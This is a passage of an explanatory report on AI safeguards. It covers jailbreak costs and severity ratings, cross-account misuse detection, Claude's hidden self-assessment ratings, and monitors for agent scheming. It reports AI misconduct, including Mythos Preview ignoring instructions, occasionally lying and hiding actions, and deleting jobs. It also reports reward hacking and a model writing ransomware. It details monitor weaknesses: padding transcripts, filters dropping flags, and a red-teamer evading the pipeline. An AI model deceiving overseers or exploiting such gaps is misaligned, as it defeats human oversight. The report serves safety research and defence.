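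Pessimists argue that a fixed filter will always lose to attackers who adapt, because they can study it for as long as they like. The strongest evidence for this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, Anthropic's automated red-teaming matched its best human testers. If attackers can automate the search, they need less skill and patience. They can also copy a jailbreak that someone else spent hours finding.

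The opposing view is that most people who might misuse a model are not experts and will give up if it takes too much effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a calculation for a hypothetical developer, covering novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

1. The developer estimates how many novices would attempt something catastrophic without the model, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed.
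2. It repeats the estimate for a model without safeguards, which would save them time.
3. It uses red-teamers to measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered despite the safeguards, and adds that time to the novices' task.

The added risk is the expected harm in the third step minus the expected harm in the first. A novice gains nothing from trying to get past the safeguards if doing so takes more time than the model's answers would save.

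The developer counts the time a red-teamer would lose to account bans as part of the time needed to find a jailbreak. Banning red-teamers would slow the test, so the developer just tells them when it would have banned them, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. For example, if a red-teamer finds a jailbreak after 30 hours and would have lost 20 accounts on the way, and each replacement takes five hours to get, the total is 130 hours.

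The hypothetical developer patches jailbreaks that spread. It finds them by rewarding people who report them, watching social media, and buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours. It also continues red-teaming after release, and must tighten its safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

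This is a good argument about novices, but it doesn't apply to a government or a well-funded group, which could easily spend 130 hours. It also depends on experts' guesses about how many people would try, which nobody can check against experience. Developers can patch only the jailbreaks they know about, so someone who finds one and keeps quiet may be able to use it until the provider notices the traffic.

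Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, but this offers limited protection because a skilled attacker can apparently avoid most of the loss. The attacks that made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate would be especially unhelpful to novices. But UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

### What it costs an expert to get through

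UK AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. But seven hours is still only one working day, and the comparison covers just two systems in one of the best-defended fields.

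In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) credits the gain to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Davies also reports that protection varied by subject, with jailbreaking taking five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. One would expect this difference when developers build a classifier for one subject and rely on the model's own refusals for the others.

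The gap may since have narrowed for cybersecurity. Davies's team recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That test involved a different system, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

FAR.AI measured the cost in money. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together on each of four models in July 2026:

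| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last figure, from FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound, because no attempt succeeded and there was no average cost per success to calculate. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so that rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The figure also covers only this search method, and another might be cheaper.

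The team deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including the one UK AISI had announced in February, so the test does not settle the dispute. It does show that strong protection against known techniques is possible, and that two large companies had not achieved it. This weakens the case for relying on cost alone. Making one model expensive to break may stop its own users, but an attacker can switch to a comparable model that costs $58 to break.

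### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), published two weeks after Fable 5's launch, concluded that people had bypassed the model's cybersecurity restrictions within days. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of answers on several sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards.

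The two sides were partly using the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behavior, is more serious than a minor one but less serious than a universal one. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, for findings with no real effect, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

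| What the score measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

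The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if there is no quick fix, or if one answer exposes a critical flaw in widely used software. A capability gain of zero makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

A rating can therefore change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the technique that led to export controls on Fable 5 would rate at or near zero, because much weaker models could do the same work.

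Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. But those tools include other companies' AI models, so a competitor's weakly guarded model can lower the rating of a jailbreak on a well-guarded one. If several companies released equally dangerous models with poor safeguards, each could point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as minor.

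## Finding misuse after the conversation and across accounts

Even a constitutional classifier that nobody could bypass would miss harms that its constitution does not cover and misuse spread across many conversations or accounts. Providers search stored traffic afterward to find both.

### Misuse that no single conversation reveals

In 2024, a group of accounts asked Claude to write text for search engine optimization, which aims to make a website rank higher on Google. Publishers often make the same request, and the spammers worded their prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's filters. *Clio* (2024), a blog post quoting the newsletter Platformer, describes how Anthropic found the network with Clio, an internal tool that uses machine learning to look for unknown threats. Only the coordination between accounts revealed the spammers, so a filter strict enough to stop them would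 also have stopped honest publishers.

People can also divide up more dangerous projects. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on jobs that someone has split into sub-tasks, giving some monitors a single message and others the whole transcript so far. But a full transcript doesn't help if the attacker opens a new session for each piece. *Magnet* (2026) addresses this case by putting the pieces from separate sessions back together and checking them against a list of capabilities that the finished product needs. Suppose the list has ten items, and three sessions supply two, one and three of them. No session provides more than 30% of the capability, but together they provide 60%, which is above the paper's threshold of 50%.

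Some harms have no classifier. Building one for every kind of harm would take a lot of work, but general-purpose models already contain some knowledge of most kinds. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared specialized monitors on the market with general models that were simply asked whether a question was harmful. The general models did far better. Some specialized monitors caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly.

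Mariaccia's team also found that models often answer questions they correctly identify as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. A model that gives a harmful answer may therefore still be able to recognize it as harmful.

### A rating after every reply

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has used this ability since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude responds with a compact rating that covers:

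- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the rating, in one sentence

The user sees neither the instruction nor the rating, and Claude does not see them on later turns.

*难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells one of Anthropic's examples. A user who claimed to be running a company security exercise asked for a script to encrypt a folder, and Claude wrote it. The user then asked for a version that would delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers, and Claude wrote that too. When rating the conversation, Claude classified it as ransomware, recorded that Claude had not refused, and gave it the highest priority, 10.

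In another example, Claude refused the request but still gave it a priority of 5. Recording refused requests makes sense because someone who is refused may reword the request and try again.

### Why the rating is cheap

As a language model reads, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it needs to process later tokens. The system stores them in a KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them. When Claude finishes a reply, the whole conversation is already in the cache, so Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens to produce a rating.

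Suppose a conversation already contains 40,000 tokens, and the latest message and reply add 3,000. If the instruction and rating come to 50 tokens, they increase the computation for that turn by about 1.7%. A separate monitor of the same size, with no stored computation from earlier turns, would have to read all 43,000 tokens, plus the rules that Claude learned in training.

According to a more detailed 凤凰网 report, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the ratings added less than 2% to computation on real traffic and took about ten tokens each. Ten tokens are too few for a sentence of explanation, so Claude presumably writes one only when it finds a problem.

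Self-assessment takes no less compute than Anthropic's 2026 cascade, which has an overhead of roughly 1%. Its advantage is that it can cover everything Anthropic's usage policy forbids, while the cascade screens for only a few kinds of weapons. It also uses the most capable model in the conversation as the judge, and running a separate monitor that capable would take a great deal of compute.

### Teaching Claude to rate its conversations

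Anthropic trained the skill in two stages, as 凤凰网 describes them. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, acted as the teacher. It worked from the full safety rules and wrote example ratings, which Claude learned to imitate. The description corresponds to this loss:

Loss = −Σⱼ ln P(aⱼ | conversation, instruction, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

- a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's rating.
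- P is the probability that Claude gives to the next token of that rating, given everything before it.
- Σⱼ adds up the penalties over the tokens of the rating and nothing else.

The sum excludes the conversation's tokens because many of the training conversations contain harmful requests, and some presumably contain harmful answers. If those tokens counted toward the loss, Claude would learn to write such text as well as to rate it.

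The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training reinforces the responses that score well. Claude rated conversations in simulated settings, and Anthropic scored each rating on whether it had a valid format, flagged violations correctly, chose the right category and subcategory, and recorded refusals correctly, and on how close its priority came to the teacher's. Because the teacher sets the standard, Claude is likely to miss whatever the teacher fails to recognize.

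### Agreement with another classifier

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those it had rated high priority.

These figures measure agreement with another model, not recall in the strict sense, because nobody knows how many of the conversations were really harmful. If there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier found 800, self-assessment that agreed 78% of the time would catch 624 of those. Its true recall could be anywhere from 62%, if it missed the other 200, to 82%, if it caught them all. The false-positive rate has the same problem, because a "false positive" may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

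A rate of 1% is also high for a monitor that reads everything. It is 20 times the rate in the earlier example of a service with 10 million exchanges a day. At that service, reviewing every flag would take more than 1,000 people instead of 53. Anthropic therefore needs the priority scores and a way to combine flags before anyone reviews them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment will improve as models do, because the model that had the conversation also rates it. 凤凰网 reports a test on models of four sizes in which recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. This suggests the method would be of little use on a small, cheap model. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two figures probably come from different sets of conversations, and the trend is more informative than either one.

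Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recognize kinds of misuse missing from its rating examples, by removing all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud and testing the model on the missing category. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and just over 90%. A linear probe trained on fixed labels would be unlikely to do this. But Claude had surely learned about fraud and hacking elsewhere in its training, including that they are wrong. The test shows that Anthropic does not need rating examples for every known kind of misuse, but it provides much less evidence about harms that nobody has thought of yet.

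### Why Anthropic does not use it to block

When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a blocking monitor, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Constitutional classifiers did far better in the 2025 test, but that test used prompts fixed in advance.

The report attributes the problem to the feedback from blocking, which lets an attacker keep changing the wording until something works. Blocking would also slow the service, because Claude writes its rating after the reply is complete, and the system would have to hold back the whole reply until the rating was ready.

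When flags are hidden, the attacker gets an answer whether or not a message is flagged, and so cannot tell which attempts were detected. The provider may ban the account later, but the ban could be for anything the account did, so the attacker still does not know which message caused it. An attacker trying to learn from bans would lose an account each time.

Like any after-the-fact monitor, self-assessment doesn't stop the answer from reaching the user. In the ransomware example, the user had the finished script before anyone could have looked at the flag. Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer.

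### Counting flags by account

Every night the system groups the day's flags by organization, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team. The grouping needs stored records, so for customers whose data Anthropic does not keep, it depends on the customer-controlled storage described earlier, which entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

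Grouping makes a mediocre monitor much more useful. The table gives an invented example in which the monitor has a 78% chance of flagging each harmful conversation and a 1% chance of flagging each harmless one.

| Flags needed to alert the safety team | Chance for a user with 20 harmless conversations | Chance for a user with 5 harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18% | 99.9% |
| Three | 0.1% | 93% |

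Requiring three flags instead of one removes more than 99% of the false alerts on accounts and misses only a few more misusers. A user with one or two harmful conversations would never reach three flags, which is a reason to give more weight to a single flag of very high priority.

The calculation assumes that flags occur independently, but real flags don't. A security researcher may trigger them all day, while an attacker who finds wording that reliably gets past the rating may never trigger one. Anthropic partly addresses the researcher's case by letting an administrator add a note to the rating instruction. The note permits work on a particular target, such as a search for flaws in one open-source program. 凤凰网 reports that Claude then lets that work pass and still flags attacks on anything else.

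### What the flags led to

In one review, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from a single customer using Claude through the API. Anthropic sent the evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organization that collects such reports. In September 2026, flags led to a gang using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate scams in which criminals win victims' trust and then persuade them to invest. Other flags concerned attempts to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation, attempts to plant hidden instructions in text Claude would read, and cases where Claude took actions the user had not authorized.

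Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment found some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that its findings helped improve the company's other classifiers. This is better evidence of its value than its 78% agreement with an existing classifier, which cannot show that self-assessment adds anything. Still, these successes do not show how much misuse both classifiers missed.

A flag is only the start of an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organizations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group divided its work into parallel streams:

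- One searched security products for unknown flaws.
- Another gathered material on foreign governments, much of it public.
- Others developed malware and broke into networks.

A reviewer who saw only the first stream might have taken it for legitimate security research, and reading public documents raises little suspicion on its own. The streams looked more suspicious together because they shared tools and infrastructure, and the group kept records that carried each campaign from one session to the next. The group also tried to break into government organizations that used the same kinds of network equipment it had been studying. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what the investigators learned to set up additional monitoring for related activity.

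Counting by account can also mislead. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. The operation ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The attacker's own tool switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

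In a case like this, the flags are spread across the accounts of several innocent companies and mixed with their ordinary traffic, so no account may have enough flags to stand out. If one does, banning it punishes a company whose key was stolen. An investigator has to look for what stays the same when the key changes, such as the tools or the targets, and warn the owners about the theft.

### Whether Claude can judge its own conversations

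Andrew O'Shei, a software developer and teacher, objects that the method gives up independence. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026), he points out that a small separate monitor may understand less, but nobody has spent the conversation persuading it to cooperate. A prompt that has persuaded Claude to help is still in Claude's context when it writes the rating.

The ransomware example is a partial answer to this objection. The user's story about a security exercise persuaded Claude to write the code but did not affect the rating. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models answer questions they recognize as harmful, which suggests that this was not a fluke. Refusing and rating are different tasks, so a user who gets around one may not get around the other. But Anthropic chose the example, and the weak blocking result suggests that attackers who get feedback can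 often fool both.

Research on other kinds of self-monitoring gives more reason for doubt. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of their own conclusions about a user went beyond the evidence, and compared their answers with an outside judge's. Models that reported fewer such conclusions tended to have more of them by the judge's count. Qwen3-8B, for example, reported 13%, while the judge found 48.7%. The correlation was −0.60, but with only 12 models, the uncertainty interval runs from −0.90 to slightly above zero.

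The researchers suspect that the models differ in how strictly they rate themselves. Anthropic's training addresses this directly by teaching Claude a common standard set by another model, so the result is weak evidence against self-assessment. It is still a good reason not to trust a model's self-ratings until someone has checked them against an outside judge.

O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment and outside controls that the model cannot evade. That seems right for misuse, but the objection to self-assessment is more serious for misconduct by the model itself, since a model that deceives its user could also lie in its rating.

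### Scoring everyone

Many users were angry when Anthropic announced the system in late October, four months after it started. One wrote that users should decide for themselves what is ethical. Others disliked the idea that Claude could help them cheerfully and then report them.

In the usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, Anthropic tells users that its safeguards team monitors for violations and may warn them, limit their access or close their accounts. Classifiers were scoring conversations long before self-assessment began. Unlike the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew in June, self-assessment does not make the answers worse, so users can rely on them as much as before.

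These replies are only partly convincing. A weapons classifier records little about most people, whereas self-assessment rates every conversation for every kind of harm, and any rating could lead to a person reading the transcript. Users cannot see or correct a mistaken rating. If 1% of harmless conversations are flagged, someone who has five a day would get about 18 false flags a year. Grouping should keep nearly all of these from reaching a reviewer, but it works least well for people whose jobs involve sensitive subjects, because their false flags come in clusters.

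The consequences can also go beyond a ban. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive, and has published no threshold for doing so. That complaint concerns what staff do with a conversation, whichever monitor flagged it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep its scoring thresholds secret, since attackers could use them. Publishing a general rule for when staff read a conversation and when they contact the police would help attackers much less.

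## Watching AI agents for misconduct of their own

A classifier for chemical weapons works from a list of forbidden content. Nobody can write such a list for agent misconduct, because the same action can be fine in one task and a serious breach in another. Deleting a folder is routine if the user asked for a cleanup, but misconduct if the agent does it to hide a failed test. The monitor has to work out what the user asked for and what the agent was allowed to do, and often has to guess why the agent acted.

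Real examples are also scarce. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past a technical obstacle, usually quite openly. Very rarely, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. The company's monitors found this in fewer than two in a million completions (single responses by the model).

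If each agent run contains 100 completions and no run has more than one dishonest completion, about one run in 5,000 would contain one. Researchers who read 50 randomly chosen runs a week would wait about two years, on average, to see the first. The true rate may be higher than 0.0002%, which includes only the cases the monitors found.

### How false alarms build up over a long run

A monitor can check an agent after every action or once at the end. Checking every action gives it a chance to stop the harm, but also many more chances to be wrong. If errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is:

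Share flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the false-positive rate per action and n is the number of actions. With a rate of 0.3% and 200 actions, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%, of harmless runs. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 actions.

In practice, a monitor's false alarms are not independent. An agent doing authorized security testing may set off the monitor a dozen times, while one that formats spreadsheets never does. If all the false alarms fell in the same few runs, the monitor would flag only 0.3% of harmless runs. The true share is between 0.3% and the 45% that independent errors would produce, so a provider has to measure it on whole runs.

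Sabotage that takes more steps can also be easier to catch. If it takes five steps and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each one, the monitor has a 97% chance of catching at least one. But this calculation also assumes that the chances of catching each step are independent, and some of the worst actions, such as deleting a database, take a single step.

A monitor that checks an agent frequently may also have to reread a lot of text. If each action adds 500 tokens, a run of 200 actions is 100,000 tokens long, but a monitor that starts from the beginning after every action reads about 10 million. Storing the computation from earlier checks avoids most of this rereading. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) tested this with two small monitors on 96 agent runs. Storage made checking every action 3.7 times as fast for the larger monitor and 1.9 times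 as fast for the smaller.

### Monitors built from a description of scheming

The constitutional method can be adapted to detect misconduct by replacing the list of topics with a description of behavior. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written definition, under which an agent schemes if it pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and actively hides this from the people overseeing it. The paper covers only flagrant cases, such as secret data theft, that would have no innocent explanation once someone had read the agent's full reasoning.

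Their monitors are "black-box", meaning they receive the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results, but not the agent's chain of thought. The researchers chose this because future models may not reason in readable text, or their written reasoning may be misleading.

Since models rarely scheme unprompted, the team generated examples in two ways:

- **STRIDE** has one model write an entire run, including the tool results, from a scenario with a setting, a user's task and, for scheming runs, a hidden objective. A second model rates how realistic the run looks on a scale of 1 to 10. The first model rewrites it until it scores at least 7, which usually takes three or four rounds.
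- **Gloom** has one model play an agent with a secret goal while another plays the computer and makes up the tool results.

Each method produced 1,000 runs, half of them harmless. The team then had to remove mislabeled examples without also removing difficult ones. A filter that looks for scheming the same way the monitor does will tend to miss the same cases and discard them as mislabeled, so the dataset would leave out the cases the monitor is bad at catching. The team therefore gave the filter the hidden plan, so it only had to confirm that the agent had carried it out.

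For the test, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in five environments with real, isolated software. In half of the 7,500 runs, the agent had a secret second task, such as forwarding a user's sensitive emails to an outsider while using the emails to schedule a meeting. A program checked whether the second task had succeeded, so no person or model had to judge the agent's behavior. The team left out failed attempts.

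The researchers measured average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.1. They tried 15 prompts on each of three models and kept the combination that did best on each set of synthetic runs. The one chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on the realistic test, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866. The synthetic examples of scheming were therefore of some use for finding monitors that detect it in more realistic settings.

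Storf and colleagues rewrote the best prompts by hand and with automated tools, and the test score stayed about the same or fell in all but one case. The prompts had begun to fit quirks of the synthetic data. They suggest that the data may be too narrow, or that prompting may be too imprecise, because an instruction that fixes one mistake changes the monitor's behavior everywhere else. If the second explanation is right, training a monitor should work better than prompting one.

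A score of 0.866 is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages over false-positive rates that are mostly too high to be practical. A monitor would score 0.95 even if it caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1%, as long as it caught everything above that. The agents had also been told to scheme, and a model that developed a hidden goal during training might scheme differently.

### Small monitors that learn from large ones

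Ferrao and Kumar describe how Sinha and colleagues trained monitors whose weights anyone can download. The training set had 8,688 runs, half of them harmless, and included runs made with STRIDE and Gloom. A larger "teacher" model read each run together with a written specification of scheming, then wrote an explanation ending in a score from 0 to 10. The monitors, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, learned to produce the same kind of explanation and score.

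Writing an explanation takes time. On the same chip, the base models took about ten times as long when they explained themselves first. Ferrao and Kumar therefore built Gleipnir, a pair of monitors that read the run and give only a verdict. The score comes from the model's logits for two possible next tokens, 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(z₀ − z₁))

Loss = −p · ln s − (1 − p) · ln(1 − s)

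- z₀ and z₁ are the logits for the two tokens.
- s is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the run is harmful.
- p is the probability that the teacher, the much larger Kimi K3, gave for the same run.

The loss is lowest when s equals p. If the teacher gives a run a 70% chance of being harmful, the monitor learns to output 0.7, whereas an ordinary label would push it toward 1. Training on the teacher's probabilities raised the smaller monitor's score from 0.716 to 0.792, on the scale Storf and colleagues used, but made almost no difference to the larger monitor, which has 27 billion parameters.

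The larger Gleipnir scored 0.951 on six sets of test runs unrelated to the training data. The strongest monitor that reasons before answering scored 0.942 and cost 229 times as much to run. At the prices Ferrao and Kumar paid, checking a thousand runs of about 12,000 tokens each would cost roughly 54 cents if the rented chip is never idle.

Gleipnir did much worse on two harder tests. Both versions scored far below the strongest model on attacks built to evade monitors. The larger version also missed most cases of reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

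The training data may be part of the reason. Before training, Ferrao and Kumar removed the 852 runs on which the teacher disagreed with the label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but others must have been right, so this step also removed the correctly labeled runs that were hardest for the teacher. Storf's team tried to avoid this loss by telling its filter about the hidden plan.

Ferrao and Kumar recommend Gleipnir as a first line of defense, not the only one. But even in a cascade, later stages could not catch the reward hacking that Gleipnir misses.

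### Why intentional misalignment is hard to test for

A red team needs to know when it has succeeded. If a monitor is supposed to prevent one particular outcome, such as an agent copying a model's weights out of the company, the team can check in a test environment whether the copying happened. It then searches for runs in which the agent copied the weights and the monitor raised no alarm, each of which is a clear failure of the monitor.

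A monitor for "intentional misalignment" is harder to test because a program cannot check intent. Suppose an agent writes code that lacks a permission check and remarks in its reasoning that the gap will be useful later. Almost anyone would call that deliberate. A red team trying to fool the monitor would start by removing the remark, which would make the missing check look like an ordinary bug. If the monitor then let the code pass, it would not be obvious that the monitor had made a mistake.

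The harder the testers try, the more of their examples end up in this gray area. Asking about the agent instead of the transcript does not help much, because people, software and a cooperating model usually produce a red team's transcripts together, so there is no single agent whose intention could be judged.

Such a monitor can still be useful before testers have a good way to attack it. A provider can set the threshold so that it flags a small, fixed share of live traffic, then read the flagged runs to see how agents misbehave in real work. Planting fake cases gives an estimate of recall, but only for the kinds of misconduct someone thought to plant. The same software can later watch for specific outcomes, and testers can then attack the monitor properly.

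Storf and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on secret tasks whose success a program could verify. Their test therefore leaves out the ambiguous cases, which may be the more common ones. Most of the misconduct that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview was open and aimed at finishing the assigned task, so it would not count as scheming under Storf's definition.

### Anthropic's internal pipeline

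Anthropic monitors the agents its staff use, mostly after the fact. In April 2026 it had two after-the-fact monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6 and able to read the agent's chain of thought. One read only what the agent wrote at a single step. The other also read the prompt, which contains the history of the run so far. The table shows what share of most employees' traffic each monitor covered, according to Anthropic.

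| Internal traffic | Output-only monitor | Prompt-and-output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The most common agent software | All outputs with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acts through a tool |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | None | A further 0.02% |

The prompt-and-output monitor also reads everything that the output-only monitor flags.

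Sampling 25% of exchanges covers more than a quarter of what agents do, because each sampled prompt includes the agent's earlier steps. If an agent does something harmful and then takes ten more actions, the monitor has eleven chances to sample an exchange that shows the harmful action. The probability that it samples at least one is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or 96%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the same calculation gives about 2%.

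A second stage then removes common kinds of false alarm and summarizes the rest in several layers, so that the most worrying actions reach the company's researchers, who read about 50 runs a week. This stage discards 95% of the flags from the prompt-and-output monitor. If that monitor checked a million exchanges a week and flagged 1% of them, it would produce 10,000 flags. The filter would leave 500, and the researchers could read only about a tenth of those.

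### How much the monitors caught

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the prompt-and-output monitor, which gave its verdict immediately, and a later version, which reasons first. The table shows how often each raised a flag on some of the tests.

| Test | Immediate verdict | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Runs that people created in an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
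| Real internal runs chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| MonitorBench Hard, a difficult benchmark | 90% | 87% |
| The same, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The last row shows that the version that reasons first flags about three times as much ordinary traffic, so its higher scores may not all come from the reasoning. The higher false-positive rate also matters in long runs. Under the earlier formula, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate that checked every action would raise at least one false alarm in 87% of harmless 200-action runs, compared with 45% at the lower rate.

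The tests with added text show how much misconduct a monitor can miss in a long transcript. Adding 200,000 tokens of harmless text, about the length of a thick novel, before each transcript lowered recall on the hard benchmark from 87% to 63%. Adding another 200,000 tokens after it lowered recall to 32%. Anthropic scored each run three times, but the benchmark has only 20 runs, so these percentages are rough.

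Anthropic considers the 32% figure less relevant to its own setup because its monitor checks a run many times, and one check should come soon after the harmful action. That is true of the most common agent software, where the monitor samples one exchange in four. For software where it samples one in 500, the run may end before the next check, or the action may be buried in the middle of a long history.

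The effect was smaller on Anthropic's own collection of test runs, perhaps because the misconduct in them was easier to spot. The monitor still caught 87% of these runs when 400,000 harmless tokens preceded them.

The output-only monitor caught 96% of the sabotage attempts in one public benchmark but only 72% of synthetic reasoning texts in which a model considered serious misconduct. In some of the texts it missed, the model had thought about a harmful action and then decided against it. Nothing bad happened in those cases, but Anthropic would still want to know about them.

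To test the second stage, Anthropic planted the five red-teaming runs in a day of ordinary traffic, and the pipeline brought four of them to the researchers' attention. With so few runs, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not tested the whole pipeline on runs designed to evade it, and regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

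The pipeline has also found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But the model twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident, and the researchers did not learn of it from the pipeline. The monitor had flagged the exchanges, but the second stage dropped them, probably because it prioritizes the most dangerous kinds of misconduct. Because it discards 95% of flags, it has to prioritize some harms over others, and it put sabotage ahead of carelessness, although carelessness was more common.

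A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several further weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The most successful strategy got past the prompt-and-output monitor almost every time. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses. It says it already knew of worse ones, which it describes only in an unpublished version of its report so that future models do not learn about them in training.

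Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit these gaps, because the model doesn't know about them and gets no feedback from the monitors. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses, it did not name them. This is reasonable for this model, but the protection lasts only while the gaps stay secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it relies significantly on "security by obscurity", which would work less well if someone had slipped the relevant information into a model's training data.

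### Whether an agent would attack more than once

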